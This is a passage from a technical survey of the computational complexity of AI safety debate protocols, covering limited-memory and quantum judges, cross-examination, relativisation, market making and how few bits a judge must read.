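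A constant-memory judge can decide a different class of problems if it tosses a few coins whose results the debaters cannot see. Demirci and colleagues proved that a fixed number of tosses is enough to decide all of P. Their proof uses a machine that has several reading heads on the question and no memory beyond its internal states. Such a machine can solve every problem in P if two players choose its moves. The judge has only one head, so Alice reports what all the heads read, and the judge secretly picks one of them to follow. To win with a false claim, Alice has to lie about at least one head. If there are four heads, the judge catches her with a probability of at least one in four.

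The first version of this judge was only slightly better than guessing. With four heads, it was guaranteed to reject a false claim with a probability of at least 17/32, or 53%. Repeating the check did not fix this, because if the judge missed a lie, Alice could keep the simulated machine running forever and the next round would never start.

Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, removed this obstacle by letting Bob concede a round. Bob concedes as soon as Alice misreports a head. If the judge is following that head, it rejects her claim. Otherwise the round ends and another begins with new coin tosses. Alice wins only if she gets through every round. For four heads and an error of at most 1%, Gezer's formula gives 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses, however long the question is. A dishonest Bob gains nothing by conceding, since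 each concession counts in Alice's favour. If neither debater follows the intended strategy, the debate may still never end, and Gezer left open whether a better protocol could prevent this. The judge still has constant memory and a constant number of coins, so the improvement came from the new rule.

With logarithmic memory and a logarithmic number of private coin tosses, the judge can decide all of PSPACE in polynomial time. Demirci and colleagues had the debaters list the values of a quantified formula's variables twice. The first list is ordered by variable and repeats each value for every place the variable appears, so the judge can check that the values are consistent. The second is ordered by clause, so the judge can check that each clause is true. The judge must also check that the two lists agree, without being able to store either.

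The judge compares two lists using a fingerprint, a short number that depends on the contents of a list but not on their order. The judge adds a random number r to every entry, multiplies the results and keeps the remainder after division by a random prime p. With r = 1 and p = 7, the list 2, 5 gives 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves 4, and so does the list 5, 2. The list 3, 4 gives 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 6. With much larger primes, lists with different contents rarely have the same fingerprint. The judge must keep r and p secret, because a debater who knew them could look for a false list with the same fingerprint.

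Anne Condon had shown earlier that a judge with logarithmic memory can decide only problems in NP if both debaters can see the coins. Demirci and colleagues found that coins make no difference to a judge whose only limit is polynomial time. The class remains PSPACE because the tree search can try every sequence of tosses and count how many favour each side.

Theorists have proved that P is larger than the class of regular languages, so the first gain from private coins is certain. The second gain, from P to PSPACE, is real only if those two classes differ, which no one has proved.

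### Two qubits

Yakaryılmaz, Say and Demirci (2014), in *Debates with small transparent quantum verifiers*, found a much larger gain. Their judge has constant memory, and both debaters see its random outcomes. Without quantum memory, it can decide at most the problems in NP. With two qubits, the basic units of quantum memory, it can decide every problem that any algorithm can solve, with as small a chance of error as the designer wants.

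Both debaters recite the full history of a computation that solves the problem. The judge follows both until they first disagree, then tosses a coin to choose which one to keep following. It has to check that each state of the computation leads to the next, but a state may be far too long to remember. The judge therefore uses two qubits, which have four amplitudes, the numbers that determine the probabilities of measurement outcomes. It encodes the state that should come next in one amplitude and the state the debater actually recites in another, then subtracts one from the other. The difference is zero if the states match; otherwise, the judge has some chance of detecting the error and ruling for the other debater.

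The encoding writes each state as a number in base m, where m is larger than the number of symbols. The probability of a wrong verdict is at most 1/(m² + 1), or about 1% for m = 10. But in almost every attempt, the judge orders the debaters to start again. For a history of only 100 symbols in base 10, the probability that a given attempt reaches the end is at most 1 in 10²⁰⁰. The theorem also assumes perfectly precise quantum operations, and the amplitudes become so small that noise in any real device would overwhelm them.

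Coin flips don't help a judge that must never give a wrong verdict, because it could fix their outcomes in advance and still be right. Such a judge with constant memory can decide only regular languages. Yakaryılmaz and colleagues showed that if it also has two qubits, it can decide at least every problem solvable in time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c.

The gains are much smaller when the judge must finish in polynomial time. One qubit lets a constant-memory judge decide whether a string of zeros and ones reads the same backwards, which is impossible with ordinary public coins in polynomial time. Two qubits are enough to decide whether the length of a string is prime. If the length is 15, Bob can show that it isn't prime by repeatedly sending "aaabbbaaabbbaaa", which divides 15 into five blocks of three. The judge rotates a qubit by a fixed angle for each letter in one block and back by the same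 angle for each letter in the next. The rotations cancel exactly if the blocks are equal, but unequal blocks leave a small chance of detection, so the judge eventually catches a false division as Bob keeps repeating the string.

In the table, a judge who reads "once" goes through the debate in order and cannot go back. A debate of "any" length can continue for as long as the judge's resources allow.

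| Judge | Debate | Class decided |
|---|---|---|
| Constant memory, no coins | any length, read once | regular languages |
| Constant memory, fixed number of private coins | any length, read once | P |
| Constant or logarithmic memory, public coins | any length, read once | at most NP |
| Constant memory, public coins, two qubits | any length, read once | every problem an algorithm can solve |
| Logarithmic memory, no coins | any length, read once | P |
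| Logarithmic memory, logarithmically many private coins | polynomial length, read once | PSPACE |
| Logarithmic memory, no coins | polynomial length, may reread | PSPACE |
| Polynomial time, with or without coins | polynomial length | PSPACE |
| Polynomial time | k statements | ΣₖP |
| Polynomial time, NP oracle | k statements, k at least 1 | Σₖ₊₁P |
| Polynomial time, NP oracle | polynomial length | PSPACE |
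| Polynomial memory | polynomial length | PSPACE |
| Polynomial memory | any length, read once | EXP |
| Exponential time | polynomial length | EXP |
| Exponential time | exponential length | EXPSPACE |

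## What a change of rules adds while the judge stays the same

A polynomial-time judge who hears a debate of polynomial length can decide PSPACE, and many changes to the rules leave that class the same. Feigenbaum (1998) surveyed several of them in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*. For example, the class is still PSPACE when a player who moves at random replaces Bob and the judge must accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3.

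In all these games, the players see every earlier move. The tree search relies on this because it works out a debater's best move from the whole transcript so far. If the rules hide part of the game from a player, the search no longer gives the right answer, and the games can decide problems in exponential-time classes. Feigenbaum noted, however, that no class characterizes such games as robustly as PSPACE characterizes games in which the players see everything.

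### Questioning a copy of the opponent

In *Writeup*, their 2020 account of debate experiments at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind called cross-examination. They had people debate tricky physics questions and wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but dishonest debaters kept using ambiguity to avoid refutation.

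One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning supported the step being challenged. Limited to 250 characters, the honest debater could not reliably explain the trick to the judge.

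Cross-examination lets Bob pick any of Alice's earlier statements and question a copy of her from just after she made it, which has no access to anything that happened later. Bob can put the same question to about ten fresh copies and quote whichever answer he likes. The judge reads only what Bob quotes. Copying an AI system this way is easy, since one can rerun the model on the transcript up to that point.

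Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four, and she counted 5 twice. Bob asks a copy of Alice what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy does not know which half he will attack. If it answers "more than 5 and at most 10", he attacks the second half, which contains only the prime 7. If it answers that 5 belongs to both ranges, he objects that they overlap. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

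Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they gave no success rates. They were more definite about the theory, claiming that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

### How three answers can settle a NEXP problem

The standard example is Succinct-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values satisfies an exponentially long list of three-variable clauses like those in the last section. Because the list is so long, the input is instead a short program that produces clause i when given i. Every problem in NEXP can be translated into this form in polynomial time.

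Suppose Alice claims that a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables can be satisfied. She cannot write down all the values. If Bob names a clause and Alice then gives values for its three variables, she always succeeds, because any single clause is easy to satisfy. If Bob had named a different clause, she could have given one of those variables the opposite value.

Cross-examination prevents this. Bob names a clause, and the judge runs the program to find its three variables. Bob then asks three copies of Alice, all made at the start of the debate, for the value of a different one of these variables. No copy knows which clause Bob chose or what he asked the others, so its answer can depend only on the variable. Alice has in effect fixed a value for all 2¹⁰⁰ variables, but the judge sees only three. If her claim is true, she answers from a set of values that satisfies every clause. If it is false, any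 set of values violates at least one clause, and Bob names a violated clause.

A dishonest Alice might make her copies answer at random. Bob then picks a clause that her more frequent answers violate, asks ten copies about each variable, and wins if any two disagree about the same variable. Alice can win only if all ten copies give her less frequent answer for at least one variable, which has a probability of at most 3 in 1,024, or about 0.3%.

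The judge still runs in polynomial time, but the debate now covers all of NEXP. If the debaters swap roles, it also covers the problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long proofs. In the last section, a judge with exponential time and debates of polynomial length could decide only EXP, which NEXP contains. To be sure of covering NEXP, that judge would also have to follow debates of exponential length. Changing one rule therefore extends what debate can decide at least as far as an exponential increase in the judge's computing power does.

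With cross-examination, the debaters are also certain to help the judge, because theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, and therefore smaller than NEXP. This is not certain in ordinary debate. Theorists have not proved that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, so the advantage of cross-examination over ordinary debate is still a conjecture, though a widely believed one.

Cross-examination also helps with computations like the earlier one with a gigabyte of memory and 10¹⁸ steps. Barnes and colleagues let Alice describe the memory at each midpoint loosely instead of writing it out, while Bob relies on what copies of her would answer about each bit. He challenges whichever half contains an error, and after about 60 halvings the judge reads only the few bits that a single step uses. If Alice misstates one of those bits, Bob quotes the different value given by a copy of her from the start of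 the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used cross-examination to reduce how much the judge reads.

This requires Bob to know what Alice's copies would answer. He cannot find one violated clause among 2¹⁰⁰ by asking even a billion questions, so the theory gives him unlimited time and unlimited access to her copies. If Alice could secretly pick one of many sets of values at random and share her choice with the copies, Bob would not know which clause to attack.

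Barnes and colleagues assumed that the debaters are copies of the same model, so that each knows everything the other knows. A commenter objected that if two copies were racing to solve different puzzles, each would study only its own. Another participant suggested building both debaters on top of a single model, so that they share activations as well as weights, but was unsure about the details. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a debater does best by coordinating with some copies of itself while remaining unpredictable to the copy it is playing against. Without an equilibrium, it is unclear what optimal play would mean for two debaters in training.

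### One prover, two debaters and a human judge

Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any PSPACE problem, provided that the verifier can toss coins. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. If it applied to human judges, a designer could do without the opponent, Bob.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing true with 1, false with 0, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. This expression agrees with "or" whenever x and y are each 0 or 1, but it is also defined for other numbers, such as 37.

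Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true for all four combinations of values, when it is true for only three. The verifier asks for a formula that gives, for each x, the total over both values of y. The correct formula is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2, for a sum of 3. To defend a sum of 4, the prover must send a different formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 37. (All values are remainders after division by 101.) The prover's formula gives 75. The verifier calculates the total itself, gets 37 for y = 0 and 1 for y = 1, and rejects the claim because 38 is not 75. Two different linear formulas agree for at most one x, so the verifier misses a lie with probability at most 1 in 101.

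With more variables, the verifier repeats the process for each one and finally evaluates the expression at a random point. A human judge cannot take the place of the expression. People can say whether a traveller would accept a twenty-hour flight if Bali is warm, and whether they would if it is not, but they cannot answer when "Bali is warm" has the value 37. As Fortnow argued, the techniques behind these proofs depend on algebraic properties that an arbitrary oracle may lack.

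A result relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that IP = PSPACE fails for almost every oracle, meaning that it fails with probability 1 if coin tosses determine all of the oracle's answers.

Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether an oracle answers yes to an odd number of the n-bit questions. An algorithm can solve this with little memory by asking every question in turn. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ questions, so a verifier that asks a million of them has only about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of asking a typical one. Changing the oracle's answer to such a question reverses the correct verdict but has almost no effect on what the verifier does, so the verifier must be wrong about one of the two oracles. No single prover can fix this, because the verifier has no reason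 to trust the prover's advice about which questions to ask.

Two debaters can settle the same question by halving, as they did with the primes, except that Alice states only whether the number of yes answers in each half is odd. After 100 halvings, the judge asks the oracle one question. The judge can now detect a change to a single answer, because the honest debater leads the judge to that answer.

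Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, proved that debate between two strategic players has exactly the power of PSPACE relative to every oracle. Their theorem allows only oracle questions of polynomial length, which is no restriction when the oracle is a person. They also proved that if the second player moves at random and the judge must accept true claims with clearly higher probability than false ones, the debate is exactly as powerful as a single prover. The random opponent in Feigenbaum's survey can therefore fully replace a strategic one only when the problem involves no oracle.

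Chang and colleagues found that a single prover can reach PSPACE with every oracle if the verifier only has to be right with probability above one half. The margin can be exponentially small, so it might take exponentially many repetitions to tell a true claim from a false one.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, has drawn from these results the rule of thumb that a theorem about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it relativises, because developers can put questions to people but cannot write people out as circuits. He treats relativising as necessary but not sufficient. The rule does not apply where the verifier is itself a program, such as a proof checker. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the same reason for making the provers compete, and designs protocols for honest debaters with limited computing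 power.

Larger classes have a similar pair of requirements:

| Class | Verifier can rewrite the problem as polynomials | Judge is a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover | two competing debaters |
| NEXP | two provers who may collude but cannot communicate | two competing debaters who can question copies of each other |
| RE | two provers who share entangled qubits and cannot otherwise communicate | two competing debaters with pointers into a table of unlimited size |

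In the middle column, the verifier for NEXP questions its provers separately. Chang and colleagues showed that this method also fails for almost every oracle, but this can depend on what counts as an oracle. According to *Affine Relativization*, the two-prover result still holds with oracles that also accept algebraic queries, but only if the queries from NEXP machines have polynomial length.

### Pointers and markets

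RE contains every problem whose yes answers a program can eventually confirm, even if the program runs forever when the answer is no. One such problem is deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program, however much time it has.

Paul Christiano's idea of pointers lets debate with a polynomial-time judge settle any problem in RE. To argue that a program stops, Alice commits to a table in which row t lists the program's memory after t steps, with one memory cell in each column. A pointer refers to a cell in the table, and the rules let the judge and debaters move it one place in any direction. If the program never stops, any table that shows it stopping must contain a wrong starting entry or a cell that does not follow from the three nearest cells in the row above. Bob passes the judge a pointer to the error, and the judge reads at most four cells to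 check it.

Irving calls this construction silly, because no computer will ever have unbounded memory. Even the position of a cell may be too long to write down, so the judge has to rely on the rules to move the pointers correctly.

Under the rules of market making, a proposal by Evan Hubinger, one model predicts what the judge will conclude, and a second model offers arguments that might change the prediction. Training should settle on a prediction that no further argument would shift. The judge may also consult the first model's predictions about other questions.

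To decide a problem in EXP, the judge asks about the computation one cell at a time, for example "What is in cell 5 after 2¹⁰⁰ steps?" The question is short because 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 bits to write. The judge works out the answer from the contents of a few cells one step earlier, which it takes from the model's predictions. The judge knows the contents of every cell at the start, so a stable prediction must be right about step one, then step two, and so on to the end. With pointers, the same method reaches R, the class of all problems that some algorithm solves in a finite time. R is smaller than RE, which also includes the problem of whether a program stops.

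### What the classification measures

Hubinger compared these proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. In his terms, a proposal accesses a class if a polynomial-time person has a strategy under which every optimal model correctly answers every problem in the class. Imitating people accesses P, debate accesses PSPACE, market making accesses EXP, and debate with cross-examination accesses NEXP.

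He first placed three other proposals in PSPACE alongside debate. In imitative amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. In approval-based amplification, that person scores the model's answers instead. In recursive reward modelling, people use trained models to help them evaluate new ones. A follow-up in July 2020, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, moved all three up to EXP. ("Weak HCH" is an idealised hierarchy of people who consult one another without pointers. The version with pointers accesses R.)

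The proposals were the same in both lists. In the first proof, the person passed the model a computer's entire memory as text, which limited the memory to polynomial size. The second proof borrowed the method of asking about single cells. Hubinger had described his classes as lower bounds, and the correction confirms that a proposal's place on the list depends partly on how clever the best known proof is.

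The difference between PSPACE and EXP probably has more to do with consistency than with whether there are one or two models. The list puts a single model that imitates a person above two models in a debate, but the imitating model answers each subquestion separately, without information about where it came from. That makes it give one consistent account, much as cross-examination does for a debater, so the list should not be read as a ranking.

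One commenter found the new proofs less persuasive than the original proof for debate. In the new proofs, people simulate a computer step by step, which nobody expects them to do in practice, whereas the debate proof follows two players as they narrow down a disagreement. Another commenter questioned whether complexity classes capture what makes AI useful. A general AI system might invent a fast method for estimating a wind turbine's efficiency that no human had thought to program, which would be valuable even though the problem was already in P. Hubinger accepted that trained models may not reach the optimum, and concluded that designers would then need guarantees that hold even for models that fall short of it.

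These objections limit what one can infer from the rise from PSPACE to RE. The judge's computing power stayed the same during that rise, whereas the large increases in computing power in the last section left the class at PSPACE. But each new rule shifted work onto the debaters. With 2³⁰⁰ variables, Alice's values would fill more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cross-examination also requires debaters who compete and play optimally, while the theorem about two separate provers holds even if they conspire against the verifier.

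Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the earlier models of debate, including the one with cross-examination, gave the debaters unlimited computing power. This left open whether real AI models could carry out the protocols, and whether a dishonest debater would have the advantage once both had limited computing power. Barnes and colleagues soon ran into this difficulty in their experiments at OpenAI when, after adding cross-examination, they turned to arguments too large for either debater to understand.

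In practice, the rule is more likely to help in cases like the iceberg, where one question fixes the meaning of one phrase and nobody has to commit to 2¹⁰⁰ values. Even there, the judge has to recognise a contradiction. In the discussion of cross-examination, a commenter imagined two copies of a debater answering "dog" and "canine". Whether that difference matters depends on the argument, and a judge who gets it wrong could rule against an honest debater for being inconsistent.

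## How little of a debate the judge must read

In the Succinct-SAT debate, the judge read only three of Alice's 2¹⁰⁰ values. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how few bits a judge must read in general, including the bits of the question.

Let f be a function that maps every string of n bits to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). For example, f might be 1 when the string contains an odd number of ones. Both debaters see the string x. Alice argues that f(x) = 1, Bob argues that f(x) = 0, and they take turns writing for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then reads at most ℓ bits from x or the transcript, and may choose each bit based on the bits it has already read. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC, is the smallest ℓ for which some protocol lets the honest debater win on every string. DQC counts only the bits the judge reads, so the transcript can be any length and the judge can do unlimited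 computation between reads.

DQC is never more than n, because the judge can always read x and ignore the debate. For many functions it is far smaller.

### One gate out of a million

The main protocol uses a circuit for f, a network of gates that each combine two earlier bits by a logical operation. The last gate outputs f(x). Alice writes down a value for every gate, and Bob names one gate. The judge reads the name, Alice's value for that gate and the two bits that feed into it. Bob wins if the value does not follow from the two bits. He also wins if he names the last gate and Alice has written 0 there, because she has then conceded that f(x) = 0. Otherwise Alice wins.

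The string 1, 0, 1, 0 has an even number of ones, but suppose Alice claims that the number is odd. Three gates can compute the answer if each outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. Gate 1 compares the first two bits, gate 2 compares the last two, and gate 3 compares the outputs of gates 1 and 2. The true values are 1, 1 and 0. Alice needs gate 3 to output 1, so she writes 1, 0 and 1. Gates 1 and 3 follow from their inputs, but gate 2 does not, so Bob names it. The judge sees a 0 where the inputs, 1 and 0, require a 1, and Alice loses. She could have put the error at another gate, but at least one gate had to be wrong, because gate 3 outputs 0 if every gate follows from its inputs. If the number of ones had been odd, Alice would have written the true values and Bob would have had no error to name.

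For four bits this is a waste of effort. The judge reads two bits to learn which gate Bob chose and three more to check it, when the whole string has only four. But the name of a gate grows slowly with the size of the circuit. With s gates it takes log s bits (in base two, rounded up), so

DQC(f) ≤ log(s) + 3.

| Gates in the circuit | Alice writes | The judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| a thousand | 125 bytes | 13 bits |
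| a million | 125 kilobytes | 23 bits |
| a billion | 125 megabytes | 33 bits |
| a trillion | 125 gigabytes | 43 bits |

A circuit with a million gates can decide whether a string of a million bits has an odd number of ones, so the judge can settle that question after reading 23 bits. Each additional bit the judge reads doubles the size of the circuit the judge can handle.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination too. Alice commits to one account by writing all of it down, rather than by having a copy of her questioned.

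They also give a second protocol, adapted from a game by Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson, in which nobody writes out the whole circuit. The debaters start at the last gate of a circuit of alternating "and" and "or" gates. At an "or" gate, which Alice says outputs 1, she points to an input that she says is 1. At an "and" gate, which Bob says outputs 0, he points to an input that he says is 0. They continue down to a single bit of x, which decides the debate. The judge reads one bit per level of the circuit and then the bit of x. This works well for shallow circuits, since a balanced tree with a million inputs has only 20 levels. But for a circuit with a thousand inputs, a million gates and a thousand levels, the judge would read 1,001 bits, which is more than the 1,000 bits of x and far more than the 23 bits needed when a debater names a gate.

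### Why the judge cannot read much less

The first bit the judge reads is always in the same place. The second is in one of two places, depending on the value of the first, and the third is in one of four. With ℓ reads, the judge can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 different places. If f depends on every bit of x, then for each position there is some string where changing that bit changes the answer. A judge who could never look at that position would give the same verdict on both versions of the string, and one of those verdicts would be wrong. The judge must therefore be able to reach all n positions, which requires more than log n reads, or at least 20 for a million bits. The DQC of the question about odd numbers of ones is therefore between 20 and 23.

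For most functions, the judge must read nearly as many bits as the input contains. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits, and counting the possible plans for reading ℓ bits shows that there are too few to cover most of these functions unless ℓ is close to n. For n = 1,000, almost every function has a DQC above 990. These functions have no small circuits, so Alice has no short record to write.

For functions in P, nobody knows whether the DQC can be much above log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that an answer would have consequences for circuit complexity, the study of how many gates a function needs. If some problem in NP had a DQC of at least log n + 6, the upper bound would give log(s) + 3 ≥ log n + 6, so every circuit for the problem would need at least 8n gates. When they published in February 2026, the best lower bound they could cite for any specific problem in NP was only about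 5n gates.

That record applied to circuits without gates that test whether two bits differ. The best bound was 3.1n when all two-input gates were allowed, according to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026). The debate protocol works with every kind of two-input gate, so 3.1n was the more relevant figure.

Both records have been broken. An OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, released on 24 November 2026, contains a proof that circuits for element distinctness, the problem of whether all the items in a list are different, must grow faster than linearly. They must grow at least as fast as n times a power of log n, where n is the length of the list, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. The paper did not highlight this result, which Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed while reading the proof. OpenAI's machine-checked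 proof covers a related kind of network, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) added a machine-checked translation to circuits with any two-input gates. In October, OpenAI had already proved a bound of order n√(log n), but for a problem in E^NP, a much larger class than NP. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) extended that result to more powerful kinds of gate.

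We can infer little from the new bound about how much a judge must read. A high DQC implies large circuits, but the converse does not hold. Even if a problem with a million input bits needed 20 million gates, naming one gate would take only 25 bits. Proving a DQC of log n + 6 would still be a new result for many individual problems. For example, *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) proves a bound of only about 2.4n gates for 3-SAT in a standard binary encoding.

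### Compressing the judge

The protocol so far needs a small circuit for f, which problems in PSPACE may not have. But they do have debates with a polynomial-time judge H, and H has a polynomial-size circuit. So the debaters first hold the original debate. Alice then writes a value for every gate of H's circuit, and Bob names one gate. If the circuit has m gates, the new judge reads log(m) + 3 bits and reaches the verdict H would have reached.

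Alice also wrote out H's computation for the earlier judge that had to check every clause. Here Bob searches, and the judge checks only one gate. In the prime debate, the new judge would not have to test whether 57 is prime or even know what a prime is.

If m is a fixed power of n, log m is a fixed multiple of log n, so every problem in PSPACE has a DQC of order log n. The multiple matters in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the judge needs only about 20 reads for a million-bit question, however complex the problem, but this is right only when H's circuit is little larger than the question. If the circuit needs n³ gates, it has 10¹⁸ gates for a question of that length, and the judge reads 63 bits.

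Compressing the judge a second time does not reduce how much the judge reads. A judge who reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, because each answer can lead to a different next read. The protocol would turn that judge into one who reads ℓ + 3 bits, three more than before.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems with a DQC of order log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the algorithm receives an extra string of polynomial length, called advice, which is the same for every question of length n and need not be computable. The result involves advice because the definition of DQC treats each n separately and allows any plan for what to read. A plan for a·log n reads, where a is a constant, fits in a table of polynomial size, which can serve as the advice.

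The last step of the proof is to show that the debate can have polynomial length. The judge can reach only polynomially many places in the debate, so the debaters can skip every round that the judge could never read. A skipped round might have influenced what an honest debater said later, so the honest debater imagines a reply from the opponent and continues as if the opponent had given it. This works because a strategy that wins against every reply also wins against an imagined one. The result is a polynomial-length debate before a polynomial-time judge with a table, and such debates decide PSPACE/poly.

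Advice makes the class larger in a rather artificial way. Suppose the answer for every string of length n is yes if the nth computer program eventually stops, and no otherwise. No algorithm can solve this problem, but one bit of advice for each length gives the answer, so a judge with that bit doesn't need to read any of the debate.

A judge who works in polynomial time with advice can therefore decide no more problems by reading the whole debate than by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. The shorter reading is enough because the debaters provide a record of H's computation and a pointer. If they produced only the original transcript, the new judge would have to read what H reads.

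### A voter who hears only sound bites

An older theorem seems to allow even less reading. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by tossing a number of coins proportional to log n and reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The judge always accepts a true claim that Alice defends well, and accepts a false claim with probability at most one half. Seven independent checks reduce that probability to below 1%, and the judge still reads only a constant number of bits.

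This result is consistent with the lower bound, even though a constant is eventually smaller than log n, because the two count different bits. DQC includes bits of x, whereas Condon and colleagues count only bits of the debate and let the judge read all of x. The lower bound comes entirely from the judge's need to reach the bits of x. For a million-bit string, their judge could count the ones itself without reading any of the debate. Under DQC, the judge must read at least 20 bits to answer the same question.

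Coins do not explain the difference, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge who may toss coins and be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 reads when f depends on every bit. For each position, they take two strings that differ only there and have opposite answers. Alice argues honestly for the string whose answer is yes, and Bob for the one whose answer is no. The transcript is the same for both strings, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading that position. Across all possible runs, a judge without coins who makes fewer than log n − 3 reads can look at fewer than an eighth of the positions. For every other pair, it gives the same verdict on both strings and is wrong about one, so it errs on at least 7/16 of the strings. A judge with coins chooses at random among such judges, so its average error is also at least 7/16, which is more than the allowed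 third.

They also showed that if a judge that flips coins reads q bits, some judge that doesn't flip coins needs to read at most q + log(N) + 10, where N is the combined length of x and the transcript. The new judge takes a majority vote over many copies of the old one, each with its coin flips fixed, and Alice writes out the whole vote as a circuit for Bob to challenge.

The 1995 theorem, however, needs coin tosses to choose where the judge looks. Without them, a judge who reads five bits of the debate can reach at most 31 places in it. Such a judge could work out alone what optimal debaters would write in those places, so debate would add nothing to P. With a number of reads proportional to log n, the judge does not need coins, because there are enough reads for Bob's pointer to show where to look.

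A random check of Alice's plain record would find a single false value among a million gates only one time in a million. The debaters in the 1995 protocol therefore write in a code that turns a small difference between messages into a difference in many places. One part of the code replaces a message with a list that records, for every possible selection of the message's bits, whether the selection contains an odd number of ones. A three-bit message has eight selections. The messages 101 and 100 differ in one bit, but their lists differ in four of the eight entries, so a judge who reads one entry at random has an even chance of telling them apart.

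For a message of a thousand bits, the list would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. Condon and colleagues first encode the message as the values of a polynomial, and then make such a list for each value. Because each value is short, the total length stays polynomial. At the end, the debater arguing for yes adds a proof that either the original judge would have accepted the decoded debate or the opponent did not encode a message properly. The judge can also check this proof by reading it at a few random places.

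Later work made this protocol shorter and less demanding. Drucker showed in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that if the original debate is judged by a circuit of size s, the new debate need be only slightly longer than s, and the judge flips little more than log s coins. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues showed in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* that the debater who argues for "no" can even write random bits.

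Bob's pointer is still the better method for a human judge, even though it requires more bits, because it leads to one step that the judge can understand. The sound bites are fragments of a code, and they are meaningful only to a judge who can carry out the accompanying test. That judge must also process the whole question, which a person may not have time to do.

### Three statements at a time

A judge might also see the whole debate but remember little of it. Irving and colleagues considered a hundred-statement debate judged three statements at a time, and observed that debates of this kind can still decide every problem in PSPACE as long as the statements can have polynomial size.

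The size matters because each statement can then record what the judge would otherwise have to remember. In the game of naming cities, each player can repeat the full list of cities so far and add one. The judge compares each list with the previous one, looks up the new city in the table and checks that it is not already on the list. No check involves more than two consecutive statements, so the judge can forget everything earlier.

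This would not work with statements of a fixed size, because the judge would again have only constant memory and, without coins, could decide only the regular languages. Demirci and colleagues point out that the judge in the 1995 theorem, unlike theirs, can go straight to any place in the debate.

A pointer can reduce the work here too. A hundred statements contain 98 windows of three consecutive statements, so a debater who sees a broken rule can identify the window in seven bits. The judge then reads three statements instead of a hundred, though each may be long. Irving and colleagues suspected that people would find judging in windows unnatural and might make more mistakes. After ninety moves, the judge in the city game must compare two lists of about ninety names, which is easy for software but tedious for a person.

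### What the judge must already know

The bounds on DQC assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The original debate about a PSPACE problem needs that power because the honest debater has to play optimally, but the last stage of the protocol does not, since Alice can fill in her record by running the circuit and Bob can check it gate by gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models would show the same pattern.

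The judge also has to know the circuit. After Bob names a gate, the judge must work out what kind of gate it is and which two bits feed into it. For a trillion gates, a complete list of connections would take about ten terabytes, and DQC does not count lookups in it. A judge can do without the list if the circuit has a regular pattern. In a simulation of a Turing machine, for example, each cell depends only on its neighbours, so the judge can find which bits to read with a very simple calculation.

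Compression requires more than this, because Alice has to write out how the judge would reach a verdict. She can do that for a judge who subtracts and tests for primality, but not for a human judge. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debaters cannot exploit the structure of a large language model judge either.

The theorems also leave out the human-judgement oracle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions to people would change the total. A gate could stand for a person's answer, but it would have more than two inputs. If Bob named a gate where someone had judged a travel plan of 10,000 bits, the judge would have to read the whole plan and then judge it.

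## Doubly-efficient debate and a fixed number of human judgements

The debates in the last section end at a logic gate, which a computer can check. In 2023, before counting the bits a judge must read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that can end at a question for a person. They wanted to ask as few of these questions as possible.

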